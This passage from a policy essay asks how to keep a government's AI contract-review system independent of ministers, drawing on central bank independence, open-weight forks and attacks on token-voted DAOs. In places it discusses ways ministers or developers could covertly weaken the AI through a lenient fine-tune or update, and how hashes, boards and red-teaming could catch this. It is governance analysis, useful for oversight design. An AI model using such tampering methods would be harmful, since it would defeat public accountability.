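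The contract reviewer's budget should arrive automatically, without a request from the finance ministry, and the ministry should not decide how to spend it. Suppose the government signs 10,000 contracts a year and the 500 largest account for 80% of the money. If the budget covers 9,500 reviews and the ministry chooses which contracts to review, it can leave out the 500 largest. It could then truthfully announce that the reviewer reads 95% of contracts, while 80% of the spending goes unchecked. Requiring the reviewer to start with the largest contracts would keep most of the money under review even after a deep budget cut.

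### What a fork can keep alive

Anyone with a copy of an AI system's weights can keep running it after a government replaces it, whereas nobody else can keep a human inspector's office running after the government dismisses the inspector. If the developer had published the contract reviewer's weights, a university could go on using the old version after the ministry replaced it.

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential definition of open-source AI from the non-profit Open Source Initiative. Under this definition, anyone may use the system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it, with or without changes. Many models that people call open don't meet it because the developer publishes the weights but keeps other components secret. With only the weights, a university could run the reviewer but would find it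 harder to check how the developer had trained it.

People can remove a developer's restrictions from a model by forking it, which means modifying their own copy. In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had trained further to answer questions about subjects censored in China. DeepSeek could not stop people from using that version, though what its own service told users remained outside Perplexity's control.

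An unofficial copy of the contract reviewer would be in a similar position. It could not stop a contract, but it could show which contracts the official system no longer suspended. Suppose the old version would have suspended 600 of this year's contracts and the ministry's new system suspends 200 of those. Journalists and opposition members could then investigate the other 400. Most of these might be harmless, as most of the contracts suspended in the first year were. But if the 400 were concentrated among the minister's donors, the ministry would need to explain why.

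Open weights also help the ministry. It could fine-tune a more lenient version of the reviewer and keep calling it the contract reviewer, instead of having to persuade the developer to change the original or pay someone to build another. Judging by the TamperBench experiments, the new version could keep most of the original's general abilities. A developer that published the reviewer under the Open Source Initiative's definition could not forbid this substitution, because it would have given up the kind of limit on use that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon.

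The outcome of a contest between two copies depends partly on factors outside the weights, including which copy the law recognises. If the Act gives the power to suspend contracts to "the system designated by the finance minister", the minister need only sign an order to transfer that power to a lenient copy. Parliament could instead identify the approved version by its hash, a short code calculated from the weights file. Changing even one weight would almost certainly produce a different code, so the ministry would need parliament's consent for the new version. The servers would have to check the code before every session, and someone outside the ministry would have to confirm that they were doing so.

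Data would be a greater obstacle for the university. Smith and colleagues describe control over data, computing and platforms as a form of power that can remain concentrated even when a model is open. The official reviewer has access to confidential bids and the company register, but a fork would have only what the government publishes. In a country with an open archive like Greece's Diavgeia, that could be enough to catch inflated prices, but it would rarely be enough to identify a supplier's hidden owner. Parliament could give accredited outsiders access to the same records as the official reviewer, with rules to protect trade secrets.

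A fork also needs a host, and many developers publish weights on Hugging Face, a website for models and datasets. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. The promise may well be sincere, but one company would then own a main library of open models and sell many of the chips that run them. A government that wanted a model taken down would have one obvious company to pressure, and Nvidia needs government permission to export its most advanced products.

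The weights are the easiest part to protect, since several universities in different countries could each keep a copy. Running the model on thousands of new contracts every year costs more. If the universities depended on grants from the same finance ministry that had replaced the original, the ministry could defund the fork just as easily.

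## Central banks and independent agencies as templates

Central banks seldom depend on a finance ministry in this way, because they earn interest on the bonds and loans they hold. They pay their staff from this income and usually pass the rest to the government. Legislators combine this income with other measures that make it harder for ministers to control interest rates. Rogoff and McCallum disagreed about whether such arrangements could work in theory, and there is now some evidence from decades of practice.

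### How legislators insulate a central bank

The US Federal Reserve has a board of seven governors. The president appoints them with the Senate's consent for 14-year terms, and one term ends every two years. A president therefore normally fills two seats in a four-year term, two short of a majority. Early departures open more seats. Lisa Cook, for example, joined the board in 2022 to complete the last two years of Janet Yellen's term.

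The president can remove a Federal Reserve governor only "for cause", which rules out removal over a disagreement about interest rates. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), adds that the Fed sets its own budget without Congress. Its governors also set interest rates jointly with representatives of the regional Reserve Banks, which commercial banks own.

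A published goal lets outsiders judge the results. Congress gave the Fed three goals: maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. The UK government sets the Bank of England a simpler target of 2% inflation. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor must explain why in an open letter to the finance minister. The Bank also publishes how each of the nine members of its Monetary Policy Committee voted, so the public can see the vote of any member who gives way to a minister.

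Some countries let the government overrule the central bank, but only in public. Canada adopted such a rule in 1967, a few years after a clash between the government and the bank's governor. The finance minister can give the bank a specific, time-limited written order, but must publish it. In Britain, the Treasury can take over interest rate decisions in extreme economic circumstances. Its order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. No government has used either power, which may be because publicity deters them or because they get what they want in private.

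### What a legal score leaves out

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, introduced the best-known measure of central banks' legal independence. They read the central bank laws of 72 countries for the years 1950 to 1989 and scored 16 features from 0 to 1. Limits on lending to the government make up half the total score. Rules on the governor's appointment, length of term, dismissal and holding of other offices make up a fifth, with equal weight given to each.

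A law that allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.83 on that feature, and a law that lets the government dismiss the governor unconditionally scores 0. If a parliament replaced the first rule with the second, the country's total would fall by 0.83 × 1/4 × 0.20, or about 0.04 out of 1. Yet the change could end the bank's independence, because a governor who can be dismissed at any time may not use the other protections.

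Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored the legal independence of central banks and also counted how often their governors changed. They suggested that a bank is probably under political control if its governor changes more often than every four or five years, because governors then leave at least as often as a typical government does. Argentina averaged 0.93 changes a year. Industrial countries whose central banks had more legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, the legal score predicted little about inflation, but inflation tended to be high where governors changed often.

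Newer datasets cover far more laws. Ana Carolina Garriga's covers 182 countries from 1970 to 2012. Davide Romelli's, published in 2022, scores 42 features, including how the central bank is funded, in 154 countries. Both still score legal texts, so neither shows whether governments obey the laws.

Governors' turnover can mislead too, because a governor who always obeys may keep the job for decades. The nearest equivalent for the contract reviewer would be a count of unscheduled changes to its weights, its instructions and the people who approve them. A high count would be a warning, but a low one would be reassuring only if the reviewer also kept suspending contracts that the government wanted.

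### Does independence lower inflation?

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, averaged inflation of about 3%. New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent, averaged 7.6% and 8.5%. Independence had no visible relationship with growth or unemployment, so lower inflation did not seem to require slower growth or fewer jobs.

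With 16 countries, a third factor could easily explain the pattern. Adam Posen argued in 1993 that this factor was the political strength of the financial sector, which loses when inflation erodes the value of loans. In his account, politically strong banks secured both low inflation and an independent central bank to defend it. When Posen added a measure of the sector's strength to the comparison, independence no longer predicted inflation. Causation can also run the other way. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan (2008) studied governors in 137 countries and found that high inflation made them more likely to lose their jobs, so a high turnover rate may partly result from inflation.

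Jeroen Klomp and de Haan combined 59 studies in 2010. They found signs that journals had favoured positive results, but an effect of independence remained after they corrected for this. Independence probably helps, but by less than the early comparisons suggested. Posen's objection also applies to the contract reviewer. A country with combative newspapers and strong opposition parties is more likely to create an independent reviewer, and would probably have had cleaner contracts even without one.

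*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson, groups countries by how far courts, legislatures and other bodies constrained the executive before central bank reform. Inflation fell most in countries with moderate constraints. Strongly constrained governments had less bad policy to correct, while weakly constrained ones could ignore the new law.

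They also described a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who can no longer print money for their supporters may reward them in other ways, such as higher government spending. A minister who can't get an inflated bridge contract past the reviewer might give the builder cheap public land or a tax exemption instead. Parliament would miss this if it judged the reviewer only by the price of bridges.

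Political pressure can work on a central bank even when its governor and the law stay the same. Thomas Drechsel collected records of more than 800 personal contacts between US presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon, who had about 160 of them, pressed the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, to lower interest rates before the 1972 election. Drechsel used this episode to separate pressure from ordinary consultation in a statistical model of the economy.

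He estimated in 2024 that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's would raise prices by about 8% in the long run without increasing output. Spread over ten years, that is just under 0.8 percentage points of extra inflation a year. The estimate depends heavily on one president in a period that also had price controls and oil shocks, so the direction is more reliable than the exact figure. None of those meetings would have shown up in a legal score or a turnover rate. People who approve changes to an AI reviewer should have to log calls from ministers and suppliers.

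### Turkey, 2019 to 2021

In 2001, a Turkish law gave the central bank control over interest rates, made price stability its main goal and set the governor's term at five years. In 2018, when the country moved to an executive presidency, decrees let the president alone appoint the governor and shortened the term to four years. Even if a scorer assumed the president could now dismiss governors at will, Turkey's total on the 1992 scale would drop by only about 0.07.

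President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan believed that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what most economists think. In July 2019 he dismissed the central bank's governor, Murat Çetinkaya, and told members of his party that Çetinkaya had not cut rates when asked. Çetinkaya's successor, Murat Uysal, lowered the main rate from 24% to 8.25% in less than a year. The lira fell, and in November 2020 Erdoğan replaced Uysal with Naci Ağbal, who raised the rate to 19%. Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal in March 2021, two days after the last increase.

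The lira lost as much as 15% of its value when markets reopened. Starting in September, the next governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, cut the rate from 19% to 14% while inflation was rising. Official annual inflation rose from 16% in March 2021 to 85.5% in October 2022. Energy prices and the aftermath of the pandemic explain part of the rise, but inflation in the euro area, which faced both, peaked at 10.6%.

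Three changes of governor in three years is a higher rate than Argentina's, yet the bank's legal goal remained price stability throughout. Publishing his decisions also posed no risk to Kavcıoğlu, because the person who could punish him wanted the rate cuts. Keeping the contract reviewer's specification unchanged would protect it just as poorly if a minister could replace the people who interpret the specification.

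The inflation statistics came under pressure too. In January 2022, Erdoğan replaced the head of the national statistics agency shortly after it had reported the highest inflation in nearly two decades. A group of independent academics estimated inflation in October 2022 at 185%, more than twice the official figure. Their method may have overstated inflation, but a government that controls both the central bank and the statistics agency can miss its inflation target and understate by how much.

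### Two American rulings on dismissal

In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. By statute he could remove her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. He alleged none of these and told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Five months later he tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, this time naming a cause. The Supreme Court decided both cases on 29 June 2026, ruling for the president in Slaughter's case and for Cook in hers.

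In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a six-justice Supreme Court majority held that the president must be able to remove anyone who wields executive power on his behalf. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that voters can hold one president responsible for how the government enforces the law, but can't if the officials enforcing it answer to nobody the voters elected. He added that officials who are free of the president often end up subservient to Congress. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from being fired at will since 1935.

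On this view, an agency exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases or sues on the government's behalf. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions without cause. The three dissenters objected that the ruling upset more than a century of practice and asked why only bodies that set monetary policy should be exempt.

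Cook won by five votes to four. The Supreme Court majority based the Fed's exemption on history, because the first Congress had created a national bank that the president did not control. It also rejected the government's argument that the president alone decides what counts as cause. Courts must consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties, to determine whether the governor is really unfit or the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture involves a similar question of intent, since the same dismissal can be a correction or a takeover.

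The ruling was based on procedure. Trump had accused Cook of mortgage fraud, which she denies, and had posted on social media that she must resign. The majority held that she was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. It did not decide whether the accusation was true or would justify removal, and it confirmed in a footnote that the president may try again to remove her.

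*Lisa Cook faces mortgage allegations as Trump renews bid to oust her* (2026) reports that on 7 October 2026 Trump ordered a closed hearing for Cook of no more than four hours. Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) adds that both sides asked the trial judge in early November to put the lawsuit on hold. The three committee members are the president's chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary and the head of another federal agency, whom he appointed. According to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026), Cook's lawyer said on 17 November that she would not attend and called the committee a façade for a decision already made. The committee had warned that it might hold her absence against her.

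The right to a hearing has so far kept Cook in office for almost fifteen months, because the courts let her stay during her case, while Slaughter spent most of her case out of office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far to the new rule on dismissal. It also quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in Cook's case and saw "serious tension" between the two decisions.

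Dismissal is only one form of pressure. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, over the cost of building renovations. WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026) reports that the department dropped the inquiry after a Republican senator threatened to block the president's choice of successor. The senator's leverage over the nomination, rather than any rule about removal, helped Powell.

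In the EU, an outside court has the final say on whether a country can remove its central bank governor. In 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption authorities barred the governor of its central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from his duties on suspicion of bribery. A year later, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the ban because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of serious misconduct. The court did not rule on his guilt. Similarly, if a minister wants to remove someone who guards the contract reviewer, judges the minister did not choose should see the evidence before the person leaves.

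### An independent operator for the contract reviewer

Parliament could apply these lessons by moving the contract reviewer from the finance ministry to a new Reviewer Board. The board would run the servers, write the system prompt and approve every change to the weights.

| Central bank device | Version for the Reviewer Board | How a minister might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Long, staggered terms | Seven members, with one seat opening every two years | Pressure members to resign early |
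| Removal only for cause | A court hears the evidence before a member leaves | Make an accusation serious enough to force a resignation |
| Own income | A fixed levy on the value of public contracts | Move spending to bodies that don't pay the levy |
| Narrow published goal | Targets for missed overcharges and needless suspensions | Control the office that measures them |
| Recorded votes | Names and reasons published with every change | Settle the matter before the meeting |
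| Public override | A published order that expires | Call the chair privately |

If the seven members served seven years each instead of fourteen, one seat would open every year, and a government with a four-year mandate would fill four seats, which is a majority. Fourteen years may still seem too long in a field that changes as fast as AI. Parliament could use the shorter terms if it let the courts and the national audit office choose some of the members, or if it required five votes to approve a change.

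The Congressional Research Service lists voting rules like this among the tools Congress still has after *Slaughter*. A supermajority requirement can force a commission to win over at least one member of the minority party. A quorum requirement, which sets the minimum number of members needed to act, can stop a commission when too many seats are empty, as happened to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

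An AI reviewer reverses the effect. If a minister drove out three of the seven members, the remaining four could not produce the five votes needed to retrain the reviewer or rewrite its instructions, so the last approved version would keep checking contracts. The rule must count all seven seats, including vacant ones, because otherwise the minister could empty seats until the loyal members had enough votes.

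A long freeze would also do harm. The reviewer in the earlier example flags prices more than 20% above past bids. Three years of 5% inflation would raise honest bids by about 16%, so if nobody could update the price data, the reviewer would start to flag ordinary contracts. Parliament could let software update the data automatically and let four members restore any earlier version that the administrative court had tested, while still requiring five votes for anything new.

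The levy should rise with spending, not with the reviewer's findings. If the government signs contracts worth €20 billion a year, a levy of 0.05% would give the board €10 million whether it suspended many contracts or none. The tax authority should transfer the money without waiting for a request, to avoid the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's problem. The Act should fix members' salaries for the whole term and bar them from working for suppliers or the developer for some years afterwards.

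A public override would give the government a lawful way to act when the reviewer obstructs an emergency response. After a flood, the finance minister could exempt repair contracts for three months by publishing an order, which would lapse after 28 days unless parliament approved it. The order would have to cover a type of contract and could not name a supplier. The reviewer would keep examining the exempt contracts and publish a list of those it would have suspended. The ministry's secret prompt could exempt urgent contracts for years, but under this rule the minister would have to defend the exemption in parliament every three months as the list of suspicious contracts grew.

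In the United States, the legal basis for such a board would probably be weak. A body that suspends private companies' contracts seems to exercise executive power, and it has no precedent in an eighteenth-century national bank. Placing the reviewer at the Fed would also be legally risky, because the Supreme Court majority that upheld the Fed's protection declined to endorse giving the Fed new regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy.

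The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, offers a better model. When a losing bidder files a protest with the office, the law normally pauses the contract for up to 100 days while the office considers the protest. The contracting agency can lift the pause by stating in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances require it. The office can only recommend a remedy, but the president can't dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. An American contract reviewer could work the same way, with the reviewer's finding only triggering a pause that the statute would impose.

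### Proposals that borrow from financial regulation

Published proposals for AI bodies have borrowed more from bank supervision than from central bank independence. *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), a Foreign Affairs essay by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, suggested a Geotechnology Stability Board modeled on the Financial Stability Board, through which finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate across borders. This model helps governments act together but does little to protect people from those governments.

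*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) sets out a detailed scheme based on Basel III, the international rules that require banks to hold more capital when they take more risk. AI companies would report dangerous findings about their internal systems to a government coordinator, which would pass them to expert groups. Riskier systems would need stronger safeguards, such as isolation from networks or more frequent audits.

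One of Mehta's measures, Cumulative Red-Team Hours, would be useful for the contract reviewer. It adds up the hours that experts spend trying to make a model fail, after multiplying each tester's hours by one factor for independence and another for access. The access factor is 1 for testers with full access to the model's weights and 0.2 for those who can only question it from outside. If fully independent experts spent 500 hours questioning the reviewer from outside, their work would count as 100 hours. So would 1,000 hours of testing by the developer's own staff with full access, if their independence factor were 0.1. Mehta describes the access factors as placeholders, and someone with an interest in the result could change them, so parliament should not let the developer set them.

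The scheme also borrows what bank regulators call guided discretion. The coordinator would publish an index of how fast AI capabilities are rising and would have to respond to it publicly, though it could still set the safeguards itself. This requirement resembles the Bank of England's open letters and would make it harder for the coordinator to justify quiet leniency.

Mehta's proposal lacks insulation from politics. It would give the coordinator's role in the United States to two existing government offices, one of whose work was redirected toward standards and innovation in 2025. Mehta acknowledges the danger with an example from finance, where the US system for designating risky institutions grew stricter in 2023 and regulators proposed to reverse part of that in 2026. Staggered terms and protected income would address this weakness, though after *Slaughter* the members might have no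 protection against dismissal.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A statistics office can publish inflation as a single number every month, but even the narrow task of checking contracts is harder to measure. In its first year, the reviewer suspended 600 of 10,000 contracts, and the court struck down 150. To find out what the reviewer missed, auditors might examine a random 940 of the 9,400 contracts it passed. If they found five unlawful ones, the best estimate would be that it missed 50 and caught 150 out of 200, or 75%. With so few cases in the sample, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 56% to 90%. A lenient update could therefore let through dozens of unlawful contracts without clearly changing the published score.

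Most rights are harder still, because protecting them involves trade-offs on which reasonable people disagree. A protective AI that screened police requests for personal data, for example, would have to weigh privacy against the chance of solving a crime. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argued in *Unelected Power* (2018) that legislators should give independent agencies only goals clear enough to monitor, and that elected politicians should keep the big choices about values and about who wins and loses. By that standard, an independent board could guard a rule that parliament had already settled, such as requiring a judge's warrant before the police can read messages, but it should not decide how much privacy citizens deserve.

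Financial markets also help to protect central banks, but nothing similar protects a contract reviewer. Investors sold the lira as soon as markets reopened after Ağbal's dismissal, which made overriding the bank more damaging, although not damaging enough to stop Erdoğan. If a minister weakened the reviewer, no currency would fall, and the losses would reach taxpayers a few euros at a time. Opponents would therefore need the published votes and test results to show that anything had happened.

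The most serious difference between a central bank and a protective AI system is that the AI system's supplier can change its judgement. A central bank buys computers and software from private companies, but none of them can change how its governors think. Even the commercial banks that own the Fed's regional banks can't do that. The regional banks' presidents hold five of the twelve votes on interest rates, and a new president changes only one of them. A developer that delivers new weights for the contract reviewer changes the judgement applied to every contract at once, even though the system looks the same.

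The Reviewer Board's independence would therefore be worth little if the board installed every update the developer sent. The board would need its own copy of the weights, the legal right to keep using them after the contract ends, and engineers who could test an update and refuse it. Those engineers would be expensive, and many of the best candidates would have worked for the developer or would hope to. If the board couldn't hire enough of them, its members could approve changes that none of them understood, even if they voted in public and served out their terms.

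## Attacks on blockchain organizations governed by token votes

A minister or builder who wanted to influence the Reviewer Board would have only seven people to target. Some technologists would instead have thousands of people vote on such decisions, using software that carries out the result automatically. Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) already work this way. *SoK* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that DAOs hold more than $30 billion, so attackers have had good reason to look for weaknesses.

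### From proposal to execution

A blockchain is a record that many computers keep in identical copies, which makes it hard for any one of them to alter. It can also store programs and money that only those programs can release. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) consists of such programs and the people who vote on what they should do. These people vote with tokens, and each token usually carries one vote. A DAO typically gives tokens to early users, developers and investors, and anyone can then buy them.

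A proposal typically goes through five steps:

1. Someone who holds enough tokens submits a proposal, including the code that will run if it passes.
2. After a delay, the software takes a snapshot of how many votes each person has. Tokens bought later don't count.
3. Voting stays open for several days. Many DAOs let holders lend their votes to a delegate, and some count only votes that holders have assigned to a delegate or to themselves before the snapshot.
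4. The proposal passes if a majority supports it and the votes reach a minimum, called a quorum.
5. The code waits out a second delay, called a timelock, and then runs.

For the contract reviewer, a proposal could contain the text of a new system prompt or the hash of a new weights file. The finance ministry could no longer add a sentence to the prompt on its own, and anyone could look up who had voted for a change. There is also a broader case for decentralization. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, Bittensor, a network that pays people to build and run AI models, aims to offer an alternative to leading models that are built by a few corporations and inherit their values and interests.

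However, a program on a blockchain directly controls only what is on the blockchain. It can pay out a DAO's treasury without anyone's help, but it can't make a ministry's server load the approved weights.

### When buying votes pays

An attacker who buys tokens can sell them again after the vote, so the real cost is the loss on resale. Suppose the attacker buys *n* tokens at an average price *p*, resells them at *q* and pays fees of *F*. If the vote can seize something worth *V*, the attack pays when

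*V* > *n*(*p* − *q*) + *F*

For example, a DAO might have issued 10 million tokens that trade at $1, with holders of only 500,000 usually voting. An attacker buys 600,000 tokens, which raises the price, and pays an average of $1.20 each, or $720,000 in total. After the attack the price collapses, and the attacker resells the tokens at $0.20 each for $120,000. Leaving out fees, the votes cost $600,000, so the attack is profitable if the treasury holds more than that in other currencies. If holders of half the tokens voted, the attacker would need more than 5 million tokens.

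Borrowing tokens is cheaper still, because the borrower returns them and bears no loss when the price falls. A flash loan doesn't require collateral. The borrower takes, uses and repays the money within a single blockchain transaction, and if any step fails, the software cancels them all.

The formula is more worrying for the contract reviewer than for a treasury, because an attacker may be able to hide a subtle weakening of an AI system for much longer than the theft of a treasury. In the earlier example, ten builders would gain 20 million euros a year from a lenient reviewer. Suppose token holders controlled the reviewer's updates, and enough tokens to win a vote cost 15 million. If a scandal cut the tokens' resale value to 5 million, the builders would lose 10 million on them and still profit within a year. If nobody noticed the leniency, the price might not fall at all, and the builders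 could recover almost the whole 15 million.

An attacker can also pay for votes without buying tokens. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, pointed out that small holders have little reason to refuse. Suppose 10,000 people each own $100 of tokens, and a proposal would make the tokens worthless. If each vote has a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the result, selling one costs its holder an average of one cent. An attacker who offered everyone $1 could buy all the votes for $10,000, and the holders would lose $1 million in total. Researchers have built prototypes of vote-buying software that hides the trade, though Feichtinger and colleagues knew of none in use.

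### What attackers used and what auditors checked

Feichtinger and colleagues, most of them at ETH Zurich, collected 28 incidents and sorted the methods into four classes.

| Class | What the attacker does | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery | Pays for votes without buying the tokens | 4 |
| Token control | Buys, borrows or already holds enough tokens | 14 |
| Human-computer interaction | Misleads voters, wears them out or exploits a voting website | 9 |
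| Code and protocol flaws | Exploits an error in the software | 9 |

The counts add up to more than 28 because some incidents combined methods. At least 19 of the 28 incidents involved no software flaw, but almost all the critical problems that professional auditors had found were flaws in code. The researchers had few audits with critical findings to examine, but audits that found nothing critical had a similar focus on code. The researchers gathered the incidents from news, social media, papers and conversations with experts, so they may have missed attacks that nobody noticed.

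Several attackers relied on voters not reading proposals. In May 2023, an attacker submitted a copy of an earlier proposal to Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of payments, with a self-destruct function added. After voters approved it, the attacker destroyed the proposal's code and replaced it with malicious code. At Synthetify, an attacker submitted more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months and found that nobody else voted. The attacker then hid a theft in another proposal, which passed without opposition.

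Voting websites can also fail. For more than three months in 2021, the popular voting site Tally mistakenly recorded some votes against proposals as votes in favour. Feichtinger and colleagues found no evidence that the error had much influence on any result.

Voters on an AI update would be in a worse position than Tornado Cash's voters, who could hire a programmer to read a proposal's code. A programmer can't read a model's weights in the same way. An update labelled "fewer false alarms on medicine" could also stop the system from flagging one builder's invoices, and an auditor who checked only the voting software would miss that change.

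### Beanstalk, Indexed Finance and Compound

Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency designed to hold a steady value, had an emergency procedure that let a two-thirds majority put a proposal into effect after 24 hours. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) explains how an attacker used this procedure in April 2022. The attacker submitted a proposal that pointed to a program not yet on the blockchain, so nobody could inspect the program during the 24 hours. The attacker presented the proposal as a donation to Ukraine.

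The next day, the attacker used a flash loan of about $1 billion to buy more than two thirds of the votes. In one transaction, the attacker passed the proposal, took the money and repaid the loan. Feichtinger and colleagues put the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million. A snapshot taken before the loan would have stopped this attack, because the borrowed votes would not have counted.

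Indexed Finance, a service for managing investments, was nearly abandoned after a hack in 2021, but its DAO still controlled some funds. On 16 November 2023, an attacker spent ten hours buying tokens, proposed taking control of the funds, voted for the proposal and then sold the tokens. A founder appealed for help, and token holders narrowly voted the proposal down.

They then proposed locking the funds permanently so that no later attacker could take them. Six days after the first attempt, a second attacker arrived with more tokens than the opposition could match. But the attacker had bought the tokens too late to vote on the lock, which would also take effect before the attack could succeed. Neither side wanted to lose the money, so they negotiated, and the attacker withdrew for about $10,000. The DAO later gave control of the funds to a small group of former contributors.

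The attackers at Compound, a lending service, were more patient. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) traced 29 wallets in *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*. The wallets obtained about 564,000 tokens through four exchanges over four months and borrowed another 118,000 from Compound itself. Other members suspected that the group had only about 325,000 in total. In July 2024, the group proposed moving 499,000 of the DAO's tokens, then worth about $24 million, into an investment scheme it controlled.

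Two earlier versions of the proposal had failed, and opponents probably expected the third to fail too. But 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes, and it passed by fewer than 50,000 votes. The group later agreed to drop the transfer, and Compound's token holders appointed someone with the power to cancel proposals.

The group followed the DAO's voting rules and presented its plan as an investment for all token holders, but it could have profited greatly at their expense. If it had kept the 499,000 tokens, it would have come out ahead unless the price fell by more than about 47%, because it had paid only for its other 564,000 tokens.

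### How few voters decide

Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Governance*, examined votes at four large DAOs up to December 2022.

| DAO | Proposals | Average number of voters | Average share of all tokens cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aave | 130 | 122 | 3.2% |
| Compound | 141 | 72 | 7.7% |
| Lido | 149 | 6.5 | 5.6% |
| Uniswap | 29 | 773 | 4.6% |

In almost every vote, the three or four largest voters could have decided the result together. At Compound and Uniswap, these voters were often investment firms, founders of crypto companies or university blockchain clubs.

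An outsider would still have had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to change most of these results. But that protection depends on the token's price and on turnout. By July 2024, the votes that passed the Compound proposal were worth only about $33 million.

Smaller DAOs are generally easier targets. Feichtinger and colleagues tested 26 DAOs of different sizes for risk factors, using data from March 2024. Holders cast an average of 5% of tokens in recent votes. In three DAOs, a single delegate held most of the delegated votes. In six, at least one holder had enough unused tokens to take a majority just by delegating them. Ampleforth's treasury, excluding its own token, was worth about five times as much as all its delegated votes.

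Lending votes can spread power if the lender can't easily take them back. The investment firm a16z has lent more than half its votes at Compound and Uniswap to university clubs, start-ups and charities. It promises not to take the votes back for at least six months, even if the borrowers always vote against it. In February 2023, Uniswap's token holders voted on a plan to expand using a messaging service that competed with one a16z had funded. The firm voted against the plan, but several of the clubs voted for it, and it passed. The promise works like a central banker's fixed term, but shorter, and a16z can choose someone else afterwards.

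### What each safeguard costs

Pahari and colleagues compared the rules of 48 active DAOs with large treasuries, selected in May 2024. Most of the safeguards they describe hinder attacks by making ordinary decisions slower or less open.

| Safeguard | How common it is | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on who may propose | 19 DAOs accept proposals only from holders above a threshold, and 13 only from approved insiders | Others can't start a change, even a popular one |
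| Delay before voting | 11 wait one to seven days, and 8 have no delay | Urgent repairs take longer |
| Quorum | Nearly all require one | A useful change can fail because too few people vote |
| Protection against late votes | Only 4 extend the vote or allow only objections at the end | Decisions take longer, or supporters must vote early |
| Delay before execution | 9 of the 24 with binding blockchain votes have none, and the others wait one to three days | A known fault stays in place for longer |
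| Power to cancel a proposal | 38 | Whoever holds it can also block good changes |

Suppose holders of 5% of tokens usually vote, and a DAO raises its quorum from 4% to 10%. An attacker acting alone would have to gather 10%, but an honest correction would also fail unless turnout doubled. A DAO can also give more votes to people who lock up their tokens for longer, as the exchange Curve does for lockups of up to four years. Locking defeats flash loans and exposes buyers to any fall in the token's price. But it also gives newcomers little influence and can entrench old holders, as Wango and colleagues acknowledge.

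A delay between a DAO's vote and its execution gives users time to withdraw their money if they dislike the decision. Suppliers and taxpayers can't leave a national contract reviewer, so a delay helps them only if a court or another body can stop the change in that time.

The strongest evidence for a veto comes from ten incidents in which someone bought or borrowed tokens to take control. Five of these attempts failed, and in each a trusted party could cancel the proposal or refuse to carry it out. Ten cases are too few to show how much the veto contributed. Yuan Finance also had a veto holder, who did nothing while an attack succeeded.

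A veto also brings back the central control that a DAO was supposed to remove. At the lending service Venus, most votes were for giving the proposer control of the treasury, but the veto holder cancelled the proposal. That probably saved the treasury, but the same power could block a proposal to replace the veto holder. If one person could veto every update to the contract reviewer, a builder who benefited from a fault could bribe that person to keep the fault in place. Feichtinger and colleagues describe a weaker veto, which prolongs a vote to give others time to respond. A similar veto could delay an update to the reviewer for thirty days while the administrative court tested it.

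Half of the 48 DAOs have a less obvious form of central control. Their members vote on a separate website, which is free and attracts more voters, but the blockchain doesn't carry out the result. At most of these DAOs, a small group with digital keys carries it out and can refuse to, so the vote is closer to advice, like a warning from Diella.

Seven of the 48, including Uniswap, had all three weaknesses found at Compound: anyone could quickly buy votes, nothing prevented a late surge of votes, and nobody had independent authority to stop a harmful proposal.

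### Leaving with a copy

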